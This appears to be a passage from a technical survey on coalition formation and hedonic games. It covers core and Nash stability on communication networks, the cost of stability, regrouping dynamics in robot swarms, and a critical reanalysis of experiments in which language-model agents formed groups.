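Much of the theory assumes that all the agents end up in one group, the *grand coalition*. Chalkiadakis and colleagues study the core without this assumption. In any core outcome, the partition has the highest possible total value. If another partition had a higher total value, at least one of its coalitions could earn more than its members currently receive, and they would leave. When several partitions tie for the highest total, a division of payments that is stable with one of them is stable with all of them.

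This separates two questions that are tangled together in a hedonic game. The analyst can first look for the most valuable partition and then ask whether any payments make it stable. On a tree such payments always exist, and Demange's method finds them if each agent's guarantee level becomes an amount of money:

$$g_i = \max_{T \in R_i} \Big( v(T) - \sum_{j \in T,\, j \ne i} g_j \Big).$$

As before, $R_i$ contains the connected groups with $i$ at the top, but $i$ now keeps whatever the group earns beyond the other members' guarantee levels.

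How hard the search is depends on the network:

| Network | Finding a core outcome | Checking a proposed one |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Fast | Fast |
| Ring | Fast, if one exists | Fast |
| Tree where merging never lowers the total | Fast | Hard |
| Trees in general | NP-hard | Hard |

On a ring, any partition other than the grand coalition leaves at least one link unused. A program can therefore delete each link in turn, find the best partition of the resulting line, and compare the best of these partitions with the grand coalition. Finding stable payments for ten agents then means solving a system of 91 inequalities, one for each feasible coalition. On a star, even checking that no group can do better on its own than under a given division of the payoff may require trying every set of workers.

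### Payments when agents can move freely

The core guards against groups leaving together, but not against an agent joining another team without that team's consent. Hasan, Gorce and Altman (2014), in *On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, ask whether payoffs can always be divided so that a Nash stable partition exists. Their model has no network. The rule for dividing payoffs must be set in advance for every possible coalition, because an agent considering a move needs to know what it would get.

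The grand coalition is easy to protect against agents leaving one at a time, because an agent that leaves has no other group to join. It is Nash stable if each agent gets at least what it could earn alone. In the job for two, an equal three-way split is therefore Nash stable, even when all three agents are linked and the core is empty.

A natural rule gives each agent what it could earn alone plus an equal share of the coalition's surplus. The surplus is how much more the coalition earns than its members would separately. Hasan and colleagues prove that this rule always produces a Nash stable partition for two or three agents, but not for four. In their counterexample, only groups of two or three that include agent 1 have a positive surplus. Agent 1 gets at least 0.43 in any pair but less than 0.1 in any group of three. If agent 1 pairs with agent 3, agent 2 joins them to get 0.09 instead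 of 0. Agent 1 then leaves to pair with agent 4, and another agent follows. The counterexample also works on a star network with agent 1 at the centre, so an orchestrator with three workers could face the same problem.

A Nash stable partition always exists if a coalition may pay out less than it earns. In the proof, payments reflect a fixed value for each pair of agents, the same for both, and are low enough that no coalition pays out more than it earns. Bogomolnaia and Jackson had shown that games with symmetric values always have a Nash stable partition. In the four-agent example, the highest values that meet these limits give agent 1 and a single partner 0.3725 each. The pair of agents 1 and 2 has a surplus of 0.86, so 0.115 goes unpaid. With these payments, any agent that joins the pair ends up worse off than alone, so the pair lasts.

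This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because it also holds for a rule that pays so little that every agent prefers to be alone. Someone outside the coalition also has to keep the unpaid money, since the members would otherwise have a reason to share it out, which would undo the rule.

### What it costs to stop defections

An outsider can also add money instead of withholding it. Suppose the outsider pays a subsidy only if the agents keep to a chosen partition. The *cost of stability* is the smallest such subsidy that leaves no group with a reason to break up the partition. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) introduced the idea for the grand coalition. The cost is zero exactly when the core is not empty. In the job for two with all links, the agents need 1.5 in total and earn 1, so the cost is 0.5, and each agent receives 0.5. An operator could save this money by deleting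 a link, but deleting the one between A and C, for example, would give B everything.

The subsidy can be far larger than what the group earns. If every coalition earns 1, even a single agent, then each of the $n$ agents needs a payoff of 1 to stay, so holding them all together takes a subsidy of $n-1$. In this case, though, the sensible choice is to let the agents work alone, which earns $n$ in total and needs no subsidy.

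In *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks*, Meir, Zick and colleagues therefore compare the total payment needed with the value of the best partition. This ratio is 1 if no subsidy is necessary and 1.5 in the example of the job for two. It never exceeds $\sqrt{n}$ on any network, and they also bound it in terms of the network's *treewidth*.

Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. One can cover a network with overlapping sets of agents, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree. Any two linked agents must share a bag, and the bags containing any given agent must form a connected part of that tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, in the arrangement that makes the largest bag as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1, because each bag needs only two linked agents. A ring of four agents, 1–2–3–4–1, has treewidth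 2, with the bags {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. Ten agents that are all linked to each other must share one bag, so their treewidth is 9.

If the treewidth is $k$, the ratio is at most $k+1$. The proof is easiest to follow when each coalition earns either 0 or 1:

1. Start with the bags at the outer ends of the arrangement and work towards the root.
2. At each bag, check whether the agents in it and below it include a connected group that can earn 1.
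3. If so, pay 1 to every agent in the bag and set aside all the agents checked on that branch.

Each payment goes to at most $k+1$ agents and corresponds to a new group worth 1 that shares no members with the earlier ones. The total payment is therefore at most $k+1$ times what those groups earn together. Every group that can earn 1 contains at least one paid agent, because a connected group with members on both sides of a bag must include someone in the bag. Games with other values reduce to this case, one layer of value at a time.

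The limit is tighter if the bags can lie in a single row. The smallest width for such a row is the network's *pathwidth*, and the ratio is at most the pathwidth. For ten agents, the best of these limits are:

| Network | Treewidth | Most the agents can need, relative to the best partition |
|---|---|---|
| Any tree | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Two orchestrators sharing eight workers | 2 | 2 |
| All linked | 9 | 3.16 |

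The two orchestrators do well because each bag needs only both of them and one worker, however many workers they share. Having only a few hubs therefore limits the subsidy better than having few links per agent. *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games*, by Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia, had proposed the largest number of links any agent has as a limit on the ratio. The later paper disproves this with networks in which no agent has more than six links but the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

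These limits describe the worst case. For treewidth 2, Meir and colleagues reach the limit of 3 with a specially built game of 24 agents, in which certain groups of seven can each earn 1 and any two of these groups overlap. Greco, Malizia and colleagues show in *On the Complexity of the Core over Coalition Structures* that the exact subsidy is hard to compute even at treewidth 2. The task itself can also limit the subsidy. For members who share the cost of a single delivery tour, *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (2025) gives a limit of half the tour's cost.

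An auditor can use the same arithmetic to draw a member out of a group. In Airiau's example with all links, A and B together need at least 90 to stay, which leaves at most 30 for C. A reward of 31 for leaving is enough to draw C away. A and B would still be a stable pair, receiving 50 and 40.

### What payment means for an AI agent

All these results assume that an agent prefers a larger payoff to a smaller one. Receiving money does not by itself give an AI agent a use for it, so the analyst has to find out how a payment could affect the agent's choices.

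Money fits the theory best when an agent holds it for an owner and has instructions to earn as much as possible. But even an agent with a budget may not care about its share. If a purchasing agent's only instruction is to buy a part for under 100, it has no reason to prefer a deal at 60 to one at 80. Its owner has a reason to prefer the lower price and may change the instructions after seeing the bill, so a payment can affect the owner's decisions even when the agent is indifferent to it.

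A compute budget, such as an allowance of processing time, matters to an agent that needs it to finish its work. It is transferable only if the platform lets agents pass it on, and an agent may have no use for more than a certain amount. Suppose the numbers in Airiau's example are units of compute and each agent needs exactly 40 for its task. The equal split of 40 each, which failed with money, is now stable. A and B could still get 45 each as a pair, but the extra 5 units would be useless to them.

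Credit for results is harder to treat as payment. The theory applies if the operator divides a fixed score among a team's members and lets them trade shares, but not if every member gets full credit for the finished component. Credit may also fail to influence an agent's choices. A score that the developer uses in training can shape how the model chooses later, but one that the operator only records after the job cannot change what the agent did during it. A score promised in advance influences the agent's choices only if its instructions or training lead it to pursue scores.

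Some payments don't change an agent's choices. The agent may not know about the payment, or its instructions may assign it to a team regardless of what the others offer. The agent may have no reason to believe a promise that nobody enforces, especially if its session will end before the payment is due. Payments are also pointless among agents that all try to maximize the same total payoff.

An agent that ignores payment can still change what the others get. In the job for two with all three links, suppose A's instructions allow it to work only in groups that include B. A and C can no longer leave together, so the requirements are the same as on the line, and B gets everything. This restriction creates a stable outcome where none existed, at no cost to the operator. But if A's instructions told it to leave for a reason unrelated to pay, no subsidy would keep it in the group.

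The analyst can test whether payments affect an agent's choice of team by offering it the same teams several times and changing only its share. If it picks the same team whether it would get 10 or 90, payments in that range won't hold it in another team, and a hedonic game describes it better. The test covers only the choice of a team, since a group that formed for a reward may stay together after the reward ends.

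## Letting agents regroup on their own

The algorithms for computing a stable grouping need a planner to collect the agents' preferences and assign the teams. Without one, an agent moves when it notices a better team, and other agents move in response. Even if a stable grouping exists, these moves may never reach it.

### Missing a partition that exists

We can extend the earlier ring of three agents, in which each agent's favourite partner prefers the third agent, by adding an agent 4 and linking all four. If all four work together on a large job, each gets 3 points. A group of three, or a pair that includes agent 4, gives each member −1. The other pairs still give 2 points to one member and 1 to the other, and an agent alone gets 0.

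The group of four is core stable, Nash stable and every agent's favourite. But if the agents start alone and move one at a time, they never form it. Two of the original three form a pair, and those three then switch partners forever, just as they did without agent 4. Once a pair has formed, only one agent at a time has a move that benefits it, so the cycle doesn't depend on the order in which the agents move. The group of four can only grow out of a group of three, and no agent wants to join a pair to make three. If the agents could agree to move together, they would form the group of four at once.

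Similarly, in games where agents judge a group by the average value of its members, a Nash stable partition always exists if no agent assigns another a negative value. Even then, agents that always make their best available move may never reach one, according to a result that *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (2025) describes.

In *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, Zech and Bullinger (2025) prove that it is computationally hard to decide whether some sequence of moves leads from a given start to a stable partition, and also whether every sequence does. Both results hold for agents that add up or average their values, under most rules for single moves that don't guarantee a stable partition. But for a small system, the analyst can list all partitions and draw an arrow for each move an agent would make. A program can then easily find any set of partitions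 that the agents can enter but never leave.

### A quantity that every move raises

Cycles are impossible if every move raises the same quantity, because the agents can then never return to an earlier partition. Such a quantity is called a *potential*. One exists when agents add up their values for each other and those values are symmetric. It is the total value of all pairs that are in the same group:

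$$P(\pi) = \sum_{S \in \pi} \; \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} U(i,j).$$

When an agent moves, $P$ loses the agent's values for its old colleagues and gains its values for the new ones. The change in $P$ therefore equals the agent's own gain. Since there are finitely many partitions, the moves must end, and they can end only at a Nash stable partition. If teams can refuse newcomers, agents have fewer moves available, so the moves still end, and the final partition is at least individually stable. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) applies this argument to groups of machines that train models together without pooling their data.

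On a communication graph, the argument can fail. Suppose A and B value each other at 1, B and C at −2, and A and C at 3. All three start alone:

| Move | Mover's gain | $P$ if all are linked | $P$ on the line A–B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joins B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C joins them | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B leaves | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If all three are linked, A and C stay together after B leaves, and no agent gains by moving again. On the line, B's exit also separates A from C, who lose the 3 points they gave each other. All three are alone again and can repeat the same moves. No partition of this line is Nash stable, even though the values are symmetric.

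An operator could fix this by forbidding exits that split a team. Every permitted move then raises $P$ by the mover's gain, so the guarantee holds on any network. Giving members a veto also works in this example, because B would refuse C and stay with A.

Symmetry is a demanding condition for AI agents. It holds when agents split the credit for each pair's joint work equally, but not when a coder benefits more from a tester than the tester does from the coder. The A–B–C example used for the stability tests shows that unequal values can produce a cycle.

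### How long it can take

A potential guarantees that the agents eventually stop moving, but they may make many moves first. Suppose $n$ agents start alone and their values for each other are whole numbers between $-V$ and $V$. The potential starts at 0, rises by at least 1 with each move, and can't exceed $Vn(n-1)/2$. Ten agents with values of up to 10 therefore make at most 450 moves. If the values have three decimal places, a move may raise the potential by only 0.001, and the limit becomes 450,000 moves.

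A penalty for moving limits the number of moves. If an agent loses 1 point each time it moves, it moves only for a gain of more than 1 point, so ten agents again make fewer than 450 moves, however finely they measure their scores. However, they may stop while small improvements are still available.

The order of moves can matter more than the size of the gains. Zech and Bullinger study additive games in which an agent can move only if nobody in its old or new group objects. If every agent starts alone, the agents always settle, and some sequence gets them there in a number of moves proportional to the number of agents. But other sequences take exponentially many moves, and it is unclear how to find a short one efficiently.

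### Robot swarms

The best-developed engineering use of regrouping is task allocation among robots. *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (Jang, Shin and Tsourdos, 2017) presents a method called GRAPE, in which each robot chooses a task or chooses to do nothing, and the robots on the same task form a group. A robot's score depends on the task and on how many robots share it, but not on which robots they are.

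The method requires that no robot likes a task better because more robots are doing it. This holds, for example, if robots split a task's reward equally and each robot's share shrinks as more join. Under this condition, a Nash stable partition always exists, and $n$ robots moving one at a time can reach one in at most $n(n+1)/2$ moves.

The proof adds robots one by one. Suppose the robots already present have settled when another arrives and picks its favourite task. If the group is now too large for one of its members, that member leaves, and the group returns to its previous size. The newcomer chose the task with one more robot in the group, so it will stay even if another joins. The robot that left may displace another elsewhere in the same way, but each robot moves at most once per arrival. The first arrival therefore causes at most one move, the second at most two, and so on.

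The robots also need a communication network that can carry messages from any robot to any other, possibly through relays. This network only spreads news of who has chosen what. It doesn't limit which groups can form, as the communication graphs in the rest of this theory do, so robots on the same task need not be neighbours. If news has to cross up to $d$ links, the time to settle grows at most in proportion to $d n^2$.

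In simulations, the robots settled well within these limits. Jang and colleagues report three runs with 320 robots and five tasks, which took 1,355, 1,380 and 1,295 moves, compared with a limit of 51,360. On sparse, tree-shaped networks of 80 to 320 robots, each move required about three or four extra rounds to pass on news. When up to 80 of 160 robots dropped out, or up to 80 new ones joined, the number of extra moves was roughly in line with the number of robots.

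The condition on preferences fits AI agents competing for a limited resource, such as a fixed reward or a shared computing budget, but not a software team in which a coder needs a planner. A single agent that likes company can be enough to keep the groups from settling, as in the earlier example of Bob, who keeps following Alice.

GRAPE can handle tasks that need a minimum number of robots, but only by giving robots an artificially high score for any task that is still short of robots, so that they fill those tasks first. This works because the designer writes each robot's preferences. An operator has much less control over what a language model prefers, and none over agents that belong to someone else.

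Recent work on task allocation has mostly used other methods. *A Global Games-Inspired Approach to Multi-Robot Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Teams* (2025) lets robots have different costs and calculates the probability with which each type should take each task. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), on assigning weapons to targets, discusses GRAPE as a complement to auction-based methods.

### Moving at the same time

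Most convergence proofs assume that one agent moves at a time and knows the current partition. Suppose a planner in one team and a coder in another value each other at 1 and everyone else at 0. Either would gain 1 by joining the other. If both move at once, they swap teams and are still apart, and they can repeat this forever. The potential doesn't rule out this cycle, because it is guaranteed to rise only when agents move one at a time.

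When several robots move at once, GRAPE keeps only one of the moves. Each robot stores its own copy of the whole partition, a count of how often that copy has changed, and a random number drawn at the latest change. If a neighbour's copy has a higher count, the robot adopts it and reconsiders its choice. If the counts are equal, the robot uses the copy with the higher random number. The same rule replaces outdated copies when messages arrive late. In one test, up to 80% of the robots, chosen at random at each step, could neither decide nor communicate. The robots needed about as many moves as without this restriction, but took longer to make them.

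This rule relies on the robots to report their counters honestly. An AI agent that reported an inflated counter could overwrite the other agents' choices with a partition that suits it. Agents with different owners would be safer with a shared log that accepts one change at a time and doesn't let any of them alter past entries.

### Seeing only nearby groups

Agents may also know only some of the groups they could form. *Dynamics in Matching and Coalition Formation Games with Structural Constraints* (Hoefer, Vaz and Wagner, 2018) studies this case for agents that leave their groups together to form a new one, when every member of a group values it equally. If such agents know every group they could form, they always stop regrouping eventually, because each new group has a higher value than any group it breaks up.

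In the model with limited sight, each agent has some permanent contacts and also knows the members of its current group, but only while it belongs to that group. A new group can form only if its members already know each other in a required pattern. The pattern determines whether a short route to a stable partition always exists:

- If all members must know each other, the agents can settle after forming at most $n$ new groups.
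- If one member must know all the others, a short route also exists from every starting point. This is the same pattern as in the rule of Bilò and colleagues.
- For any other connected pattern, such as four agents who each know the next one in a row, there are cases in which every route is exponentially long.

The long routes arise because agents lose contacts when a group breaks up. Hoefer and colleagues build a chain of stages in which each stage needs two temporary contacts, and the agents must go through the previous stage once to get each contact. With ten stages, the first group has to form 1,024 times, and with twenty, more than a million times. Each stage adds only a dozen agents for the pattern of four in a row.

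Letting agents also use contacts of contacts doesn't solve the problem, since exponentially long routes then occur even with groups of at most three. For pairs, a short route exists if each agent can see two steps away, but agents that move in random order may take exponentially long to find it. Hoefer and Wagner note in *Matching Dynamics with Constraints* (2014) that convergence improves drastically if agents have random memory. AI agents that keep a directory of former colleagues might therefore settle faster than agents that start each session afresh.

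Limited sight can also make agents stop too early, at a partition that lasts only because nobody has discovered a better group. An update that opens new channels could then break up teams that had seemed stable. Predicting where the agents will stop is also hard. Hoefer and colleagues prove that deciding whether agents can get from a given start to a given stable partition is NP-complete, even in ordinary two-sided matching with full sight.

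The guarantee for groups with equal scores no longer holds if one group can shut down another that shares none of its members. In an example with six agents, pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 are equally valuable, but 5–6 shuts down 1–2, 3–4 shuts down 5–6, and 1–2 shuts down 3–4. Starting from 1–2, the pairs replace each other forever. Software teams could behave this way if each needs a resource that another is holding.

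Sultana and Kavitha (2024), in *Cooperate or Compete*, find similar cycles among players who share congested resources and whose earnings depend on how the others group. When there are fewer worthwhile resources than players and communication costs are low, no partition is stable. Higher costs can make some partitions stable, but very high costs make all of them unstable again.

### How good the result is

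Agents may settle on a partition that is much worse than the best one. The *price of anarchy* is the value of the best partition divided by the value of the worst stable one. The *price of stability* divides by the value of the best stable partition instead. A ratio of 1 means that the stable partition is as good as the best one. When lower values are better, as with costs, both ratios are inverted.

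If a task's total score never falls when another robot joins, any Nash stable partition in GRAPE achieves at least half the best possible total score (a price of anarchy of at most 2). In simulations with 12 robots and three tasks, the result was close to the best possible in almost every run.

Bilò and colleagues calculate both prices for their game, in which every agent wants to be in the largest group it can. They use two measures, the number of agents that are in a group with others and the number of groups, where fewer groups are better. In a ten-agent version of their worst case for the price of anarchy, agent 1 has links to agents 2 and 3, and agent 3 also has links to agents 4 to 10.

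| Partition | Agents with company | Groups | Nash stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4, …, 10} | 10 | 2 | No |
| {1, 3, 4, …, 10}, {2} | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| {1, 2, 3}, and the rest alone | 3 | 8 | Yes |

The first partition is best on both measures, but agent 1 leaves agent 2 for the larger group, which produces the second partition. The third partition is stable because agents 4 to 10 have no links to each other, and if any of them joined the group of three, no member of that group would be linked to all the others. The price of anarchy on this network is therefore 10/3 for company and 8/2 = 4 for the number of groups. The price of stability is 10/9 for company and 1 for the number of groups.

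If the agents start alone, the first two moves can decide the result. If agent 2 joins agent 1 and agent 3 then joins them, the other seven stay alone for good. If agents 4 and 5 join agent 3 first, the large group can grow. The third partition lasts only if agents move one at a time. It isn't core stable, since agents 1 and 3 would both gain by forming a group of nine with agents 4 to 10.

For $n$ agents, the price of anarchy in this game can reach $n/3$ for company and $(n-2)/2$ for the number of groups. The table gives the limits for 100 agents on the least favourable networks, with a range where the exact limit is unknown:

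| Best partition compared with | Company | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Worst Nash stable partition | 33.3 | 49 |
| Worst core stable partition | 9.1 | 25 to 25.6 |
| Best Nash stable partition | 5.3 to 9.1 | 25 to 25.6 |

Letting agents move together lowers the worst-case loss considerably, but even the best stable partition can be poor. The example behind the figure of 5.3 resembles a system with several orchestrators. Ten leads are linked to each other, and each has nine workers linked only to it. If every lead worked with its own workers, no agent would be alone. But each lead prefers a larger group, so the leads leave their workers to join each other. Every Nash stable partition puts the ten leads in one group with the nine workers of a single lead and leaves the other 81 workers alone.

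This result depends on agents caring only about the size of their group. An operator would create that incentive by crediting orchestrators for the number of agents they work with, but might avoid it by crediting them for finished work instead.

The losses are much smaller on networks without a *claw*, which is an agent with three contacts who have no links to each other. Lines, rings and fully linked networks have no claws, but an orchestrator with three workers who aren't linked to each other forms one. Without claws, neither price exceeds 2 on either measure. For example, in any Nash stable partition of a line of ten agents, at least six share a group with another agent.

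On these networks, an operator can also improve the result by controlling which agents move first. When several want to move, the operator gives priority to those that aren't coordinating their group. Bilò and colleagues prove that the agents then reach a Nash stable partition with no more groups than they started with.

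## Measuring stability among language-model agents

The results on regrouping assume that each agent has a fixed ranking of the groups it could join and moves whenever it would gain. Guo and colleagues tested language models in this situation. With the best prompt, 73.2% of episodes ended in a Nash stable partition, where no single agent wants to switch groups or be alone. But they counted a partition as stable if the agents said they didn't want to move. Under the study's payoff formula, any agent in a group would earn far more by leaving.

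### Six agents and 2,400 episodes

The six agents ran on three models from 2024, with two agents per model. The researchers scored each agent on 100 questions per skill and gave the two agents on the same model different system prompts, one analytical and one creative:

| Agent | Model | Mathematics | Facts | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 2 | GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
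| 3 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 4 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 5 | Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 6 | Llama 3 70B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

A group's value is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a coordination cost that grows with its size. The members share the value equally. If $c_{ik}$ is agent $i$'s score in skill $k$, then

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max_{i \in S} c_{ik} - 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}, \qquad v_i(S) = \frac{v(S)}{|S|}.$$

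In each episode, the agents formed groups to answer one question. Every round, each agent saw the current partition and said whether it would rather stay or switch, and one agent moved. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds, in which case it counted as unstable. To confirm that a partition was stable, the researchers asked each agent about every group it could join and about being alone, repeating each question three times and taking the majority answer.

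The study compared six ways of forming groups, with 400 episodes each. The most successful was Coalition-of-Thought, a prompt that tells an agent to list the members' skills, look for complementary strengths, estimate how well each group would perform, consider the effort of coordinating, and then state a preference.

| Method | Nash stable | Same answer when asked again | Accuracy on the questions |
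|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Plain prompt | 41.8% | 64% | 0.72 |
| Greedy rule (join the group with the highest payoff) | 52.1% | 71% | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 0.75 |
| Majority vote over several chains of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% | 0.81 |

Removing the step on complementary strengths lowered the rate the most, by 7.8 percentage points, while removing the step on coordination costs lowered it by 2.4. With Coalition-of-Thought, six Claude agents reached 81.2% and six Llama agents reached 62.3%.

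Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 73.2% with six, 64.8% with eight and 57.2% with ten. The average number of rounds rose from 7.2 to 28.3. If the 30-round limit also applied to ten agents, some of those episodes may have failed only because they reached it.

### Noisy preferences and the consistency bound

Guo and colleagues don't expect a language model to compare groups perfectly. In their model, an agent is sure to prefer the better of two groups only if its payoff there is higher by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. They estimate this margin at 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. A related formula from economics gives the probability that agent $i$ chooses group $S$ over group $T$:

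$$\Pr[S \text{ over } T] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_i(S) - v_i(T))/\varepsilon}}.$$

If one group pays a GPT-4 agent 0.15 more than another, the agent picks it about 73% of the time.

*Preference consistency* is the probability that an agent gives the same answer when asked to compare the same two groups again. It differs from accuracy, since an agent that always picks the worse group is perfectly consistent. The study uses consistency to calculate a minimum rate of stability. It counts about 15 decisions for six agents. Five are close calls, which agents answer consistently 86% of the time under Coalition-of-Thought, and ten are easy, with a consistency of 98%. When all answers are consistent, about 90% of episodes end in a stable partition. If the decisions are independent, the probability of stability is at least

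$$0.86^5 \times 0.98^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.470 \times 0.817 \times 0.90 \approx 0.35.$$

The observed 73.2% is well above this bound, but that is weak support for the theory. With the plain prompt's consistency of 64%, the same calculation gives a bound of 8%, while the observed figure is 41.8%, so the agents could behave quite differently and still satisfy the bound. The figure of 0.90 also comes from the experiment, and the theory guarantees only 0.38, which would lower the bound to 0.15.

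Across the five methods other than random grouping, stability rises almost linearly with consistency, and Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency is the main cause. However, the methods with more consistent answers also produced preferences closer to the payoff formula, and five data points are too few to separate the two effects. Part of the link also comes from the test itself, because the final check repeats much the same questions as the earlier rounds, so an agent that keeps changing its answers is likely to fail it.

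### What the agents would have earned

The payoffs follow directly from the skill scores. For agent 1 alone and for the best possible pair, agents 1 and 4, the calculation is:

- Agent 1 alone: $(0.68 + 0.73 + 0.76)/3 - 0.15 = 0.723 - 0.150 = 0.573$.
- Agents 1 and 4 together: $(0.68 + 0.81 + 0.76)/3 - 0.15 \times 2^{1.3} = 0.750 - 0.369 = 0.381$, or 0.190 each.

Agent 1 therefore loses two thirds of its payoff by joining its best partner. The same is true, roughly, of all the others:

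| Agent | Alone | In its best pair | In its best group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In groups of four or more, every member's payoff is negative. An agent in any group gets at most 0.19 and could get at least 0.51 by leaving, so the only Nash stable partition is the one with everyone alone. This is also the only core stable partition.

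Small errors in the skill scores or the coordination cost wouldn't change this. Even a pair with perfect scores in all three skills would give each member only 0.32. With no coordination cost, the best pair would give each member 0.38, but every agent would get at least 0.66 alone. The equal split causes this, because a partner halves an agent's share but raises its average skill score by at most 0.06.

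Yet under Coalition-of-Thought, the six agents formed 2.8 groups on average, with about 2.1 members each. An episode that ends with every agent alone has six groups, and any other episode has at least one. So at most 36% of episodes could have ended with every agent alone, since $0.36 \times 6 + 0.64 \times 1 = 2.8$. The study counts 73.2% of partitions as stable, so at least about half of those had some agents grouped together and are not stable under its payoffs.

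The results for the two simplest methods don't fit the formula either. An agent that follows the greedy rule would always leave its group to be alone, so every episode should end in the stable partition, but the reported rate is 52.1%. If random grouping made each of the 203 possible partitions of six agents equally likely, it would produce the stable one about 0.5% of the time, but the reported rate is 28.3%.

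The study measures *stated stability* (no agent says it would rather be elsewhere) rather than *payoff stability* (no agent would earn more elsewhere).

### Why the agents stayed in groups

Much of the gap probably comes from the prompt. The template in the paper's appendix shows an agent its own scores and each group's best score for each skill. It leaves out the cost formula and the fact that members split the value equally. Adding a member never lowers a group's best scores, so larger groups tend to look better to the agent.

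In one episode that the paper describes as stable, agent 1 starts alone and joins agents 2 and 3 because its skill in mathematics complements their factual knowledge. By the formula, the move lowers agent 1's payoff from 0.57 to 0.04 and the payoffs of agents 2 and 3 from 0.18 to 0.04. In another example, agent 1 estimates its current group's performance at 0.42 and the coordination cost at 0.44, which would leave a negative amount to share, but it then estimates its own share at 0.14.

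Noise of the size that Guo and colleagues estimate doesn't explain the groups. Every agent earns at least 0.33 more alone than in its best pair. This is more than the largest margin, 0.22, so Guo and colleagues' model predicts that all six agents would prefer to be alone. Under the probability formula, the agents would still choose being alone over their best pair 82% to 94% of the time.

Language-model agents may also take other agents' payoffs into account. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) models an agent's objective as its own payoff, plus a weighted term for other agents' payoffs, minus a penalty for acting differently from them. But giving weight to others' payoffs wouldn't produce groups here, because the six agents earn 3.29 in total when they are all alone and at most 1.10 in three pairs.

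A more favourable explanation is that the agents wanted to answer the questions correctly and expected partners to help. Accuracy was highest with Coalition-of-Thought, and groups that mixed models answered more accurately than groups that used only one. If this explanation is right, the payoff formula poorly describes what the agents wanted, and their stated preferences may be a better guide. Testing this would require comparing each group's accuracy with that of the groups its members turned down. Under Coalition-of-Thought, the agents' preferences had a correlation of 0.71 with the formula's ranking, so they didn't ignore it entirely. They may have judged larger groups sensibly but overlooked how well they would do alone.

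Any agent could join any group, so the study doesn't test the effect of a communication graph. With these payoffs, the partition with every agent alone would still be the only stable one on any network, because agents can always leave a group to be alone.

### Later accounts of the study

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis completed a month after the paper, repeats the figures of 41.8%, 58.4% and 73.2%. But it attributes them to games with 4, 8 and 16 agents, while the paper gives them for games with six. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the paper reports 82.3% for four agents and 64.8% for eight. If the thesis gives each size equal weight, an average of 73.2% would require a rate of 72.5% for sixteen agents, which is higher than the paper's rate for eight or ten.

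The thesis also replaces the consistency bound with a guarantee that $n$ agents reach stability with probability at least $1 - n\varepsilon - \eta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that an agent misjudges a choice within the few steps it looks ahead, and $\eta$ is the chance that the preferences require looking further. For sixteen agents, this lower bound is above zero only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.06. The thesis gives upper limits of 0.127 to 0.207 on a similar error rate for the three models.

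*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) cites the 2,400 episodes as a higher standard of evidence than its own simulation. It proposes experiments with real agents on software tasks, where unit tests could measure the quality of a group's work. They would compare success, cost and speed, but not stability. Neither Guo nor Eslami recalculates the payoffs from the skill scores.

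### Experiments that come closer

A more recent study shows that a language model can follow its payoffs closely when it sees them. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of a Qwen model represent different groups and told each to get the best payoff for its own group. One copy chose a plan from a list of four, and all three then voted. If anyone voted no, each group received a fallback payoff. Each voter saw what its group would get from the plan and from the fallback. In the final experiment, the voters approved all 37 plans that helped every group. The other 83 plans would have left one group worse off, and that group's representative vetoed each one.

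The copies that chose the plans did much worse. Two of the four plans always benefited every group, but the proposer got one of these approved in only 6 of 60 games. This rose to 31 when the prompt also showed how many groups would gain from each plan. In one game, the fallback gave the proposer 41 and each of the others 42. One plan would have given the proposer 57 and the others 47 and 50. The proposer instead chose a plan that gave it 77 but left another group with 33, and that group's representative vetoed the plan.

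Individual stability relies on members refusing newcomers who would harm them, and Ali's voters were reliable at a similar task. Core stability assumes agents will find and propose any group whose members would all gain, but Ali's proposers often missed such opportunities. Groups of language models may therefore last even when they aren't core stable, which matters when choosing a stability test. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes mainly from one model and the three representatives could not regroup.

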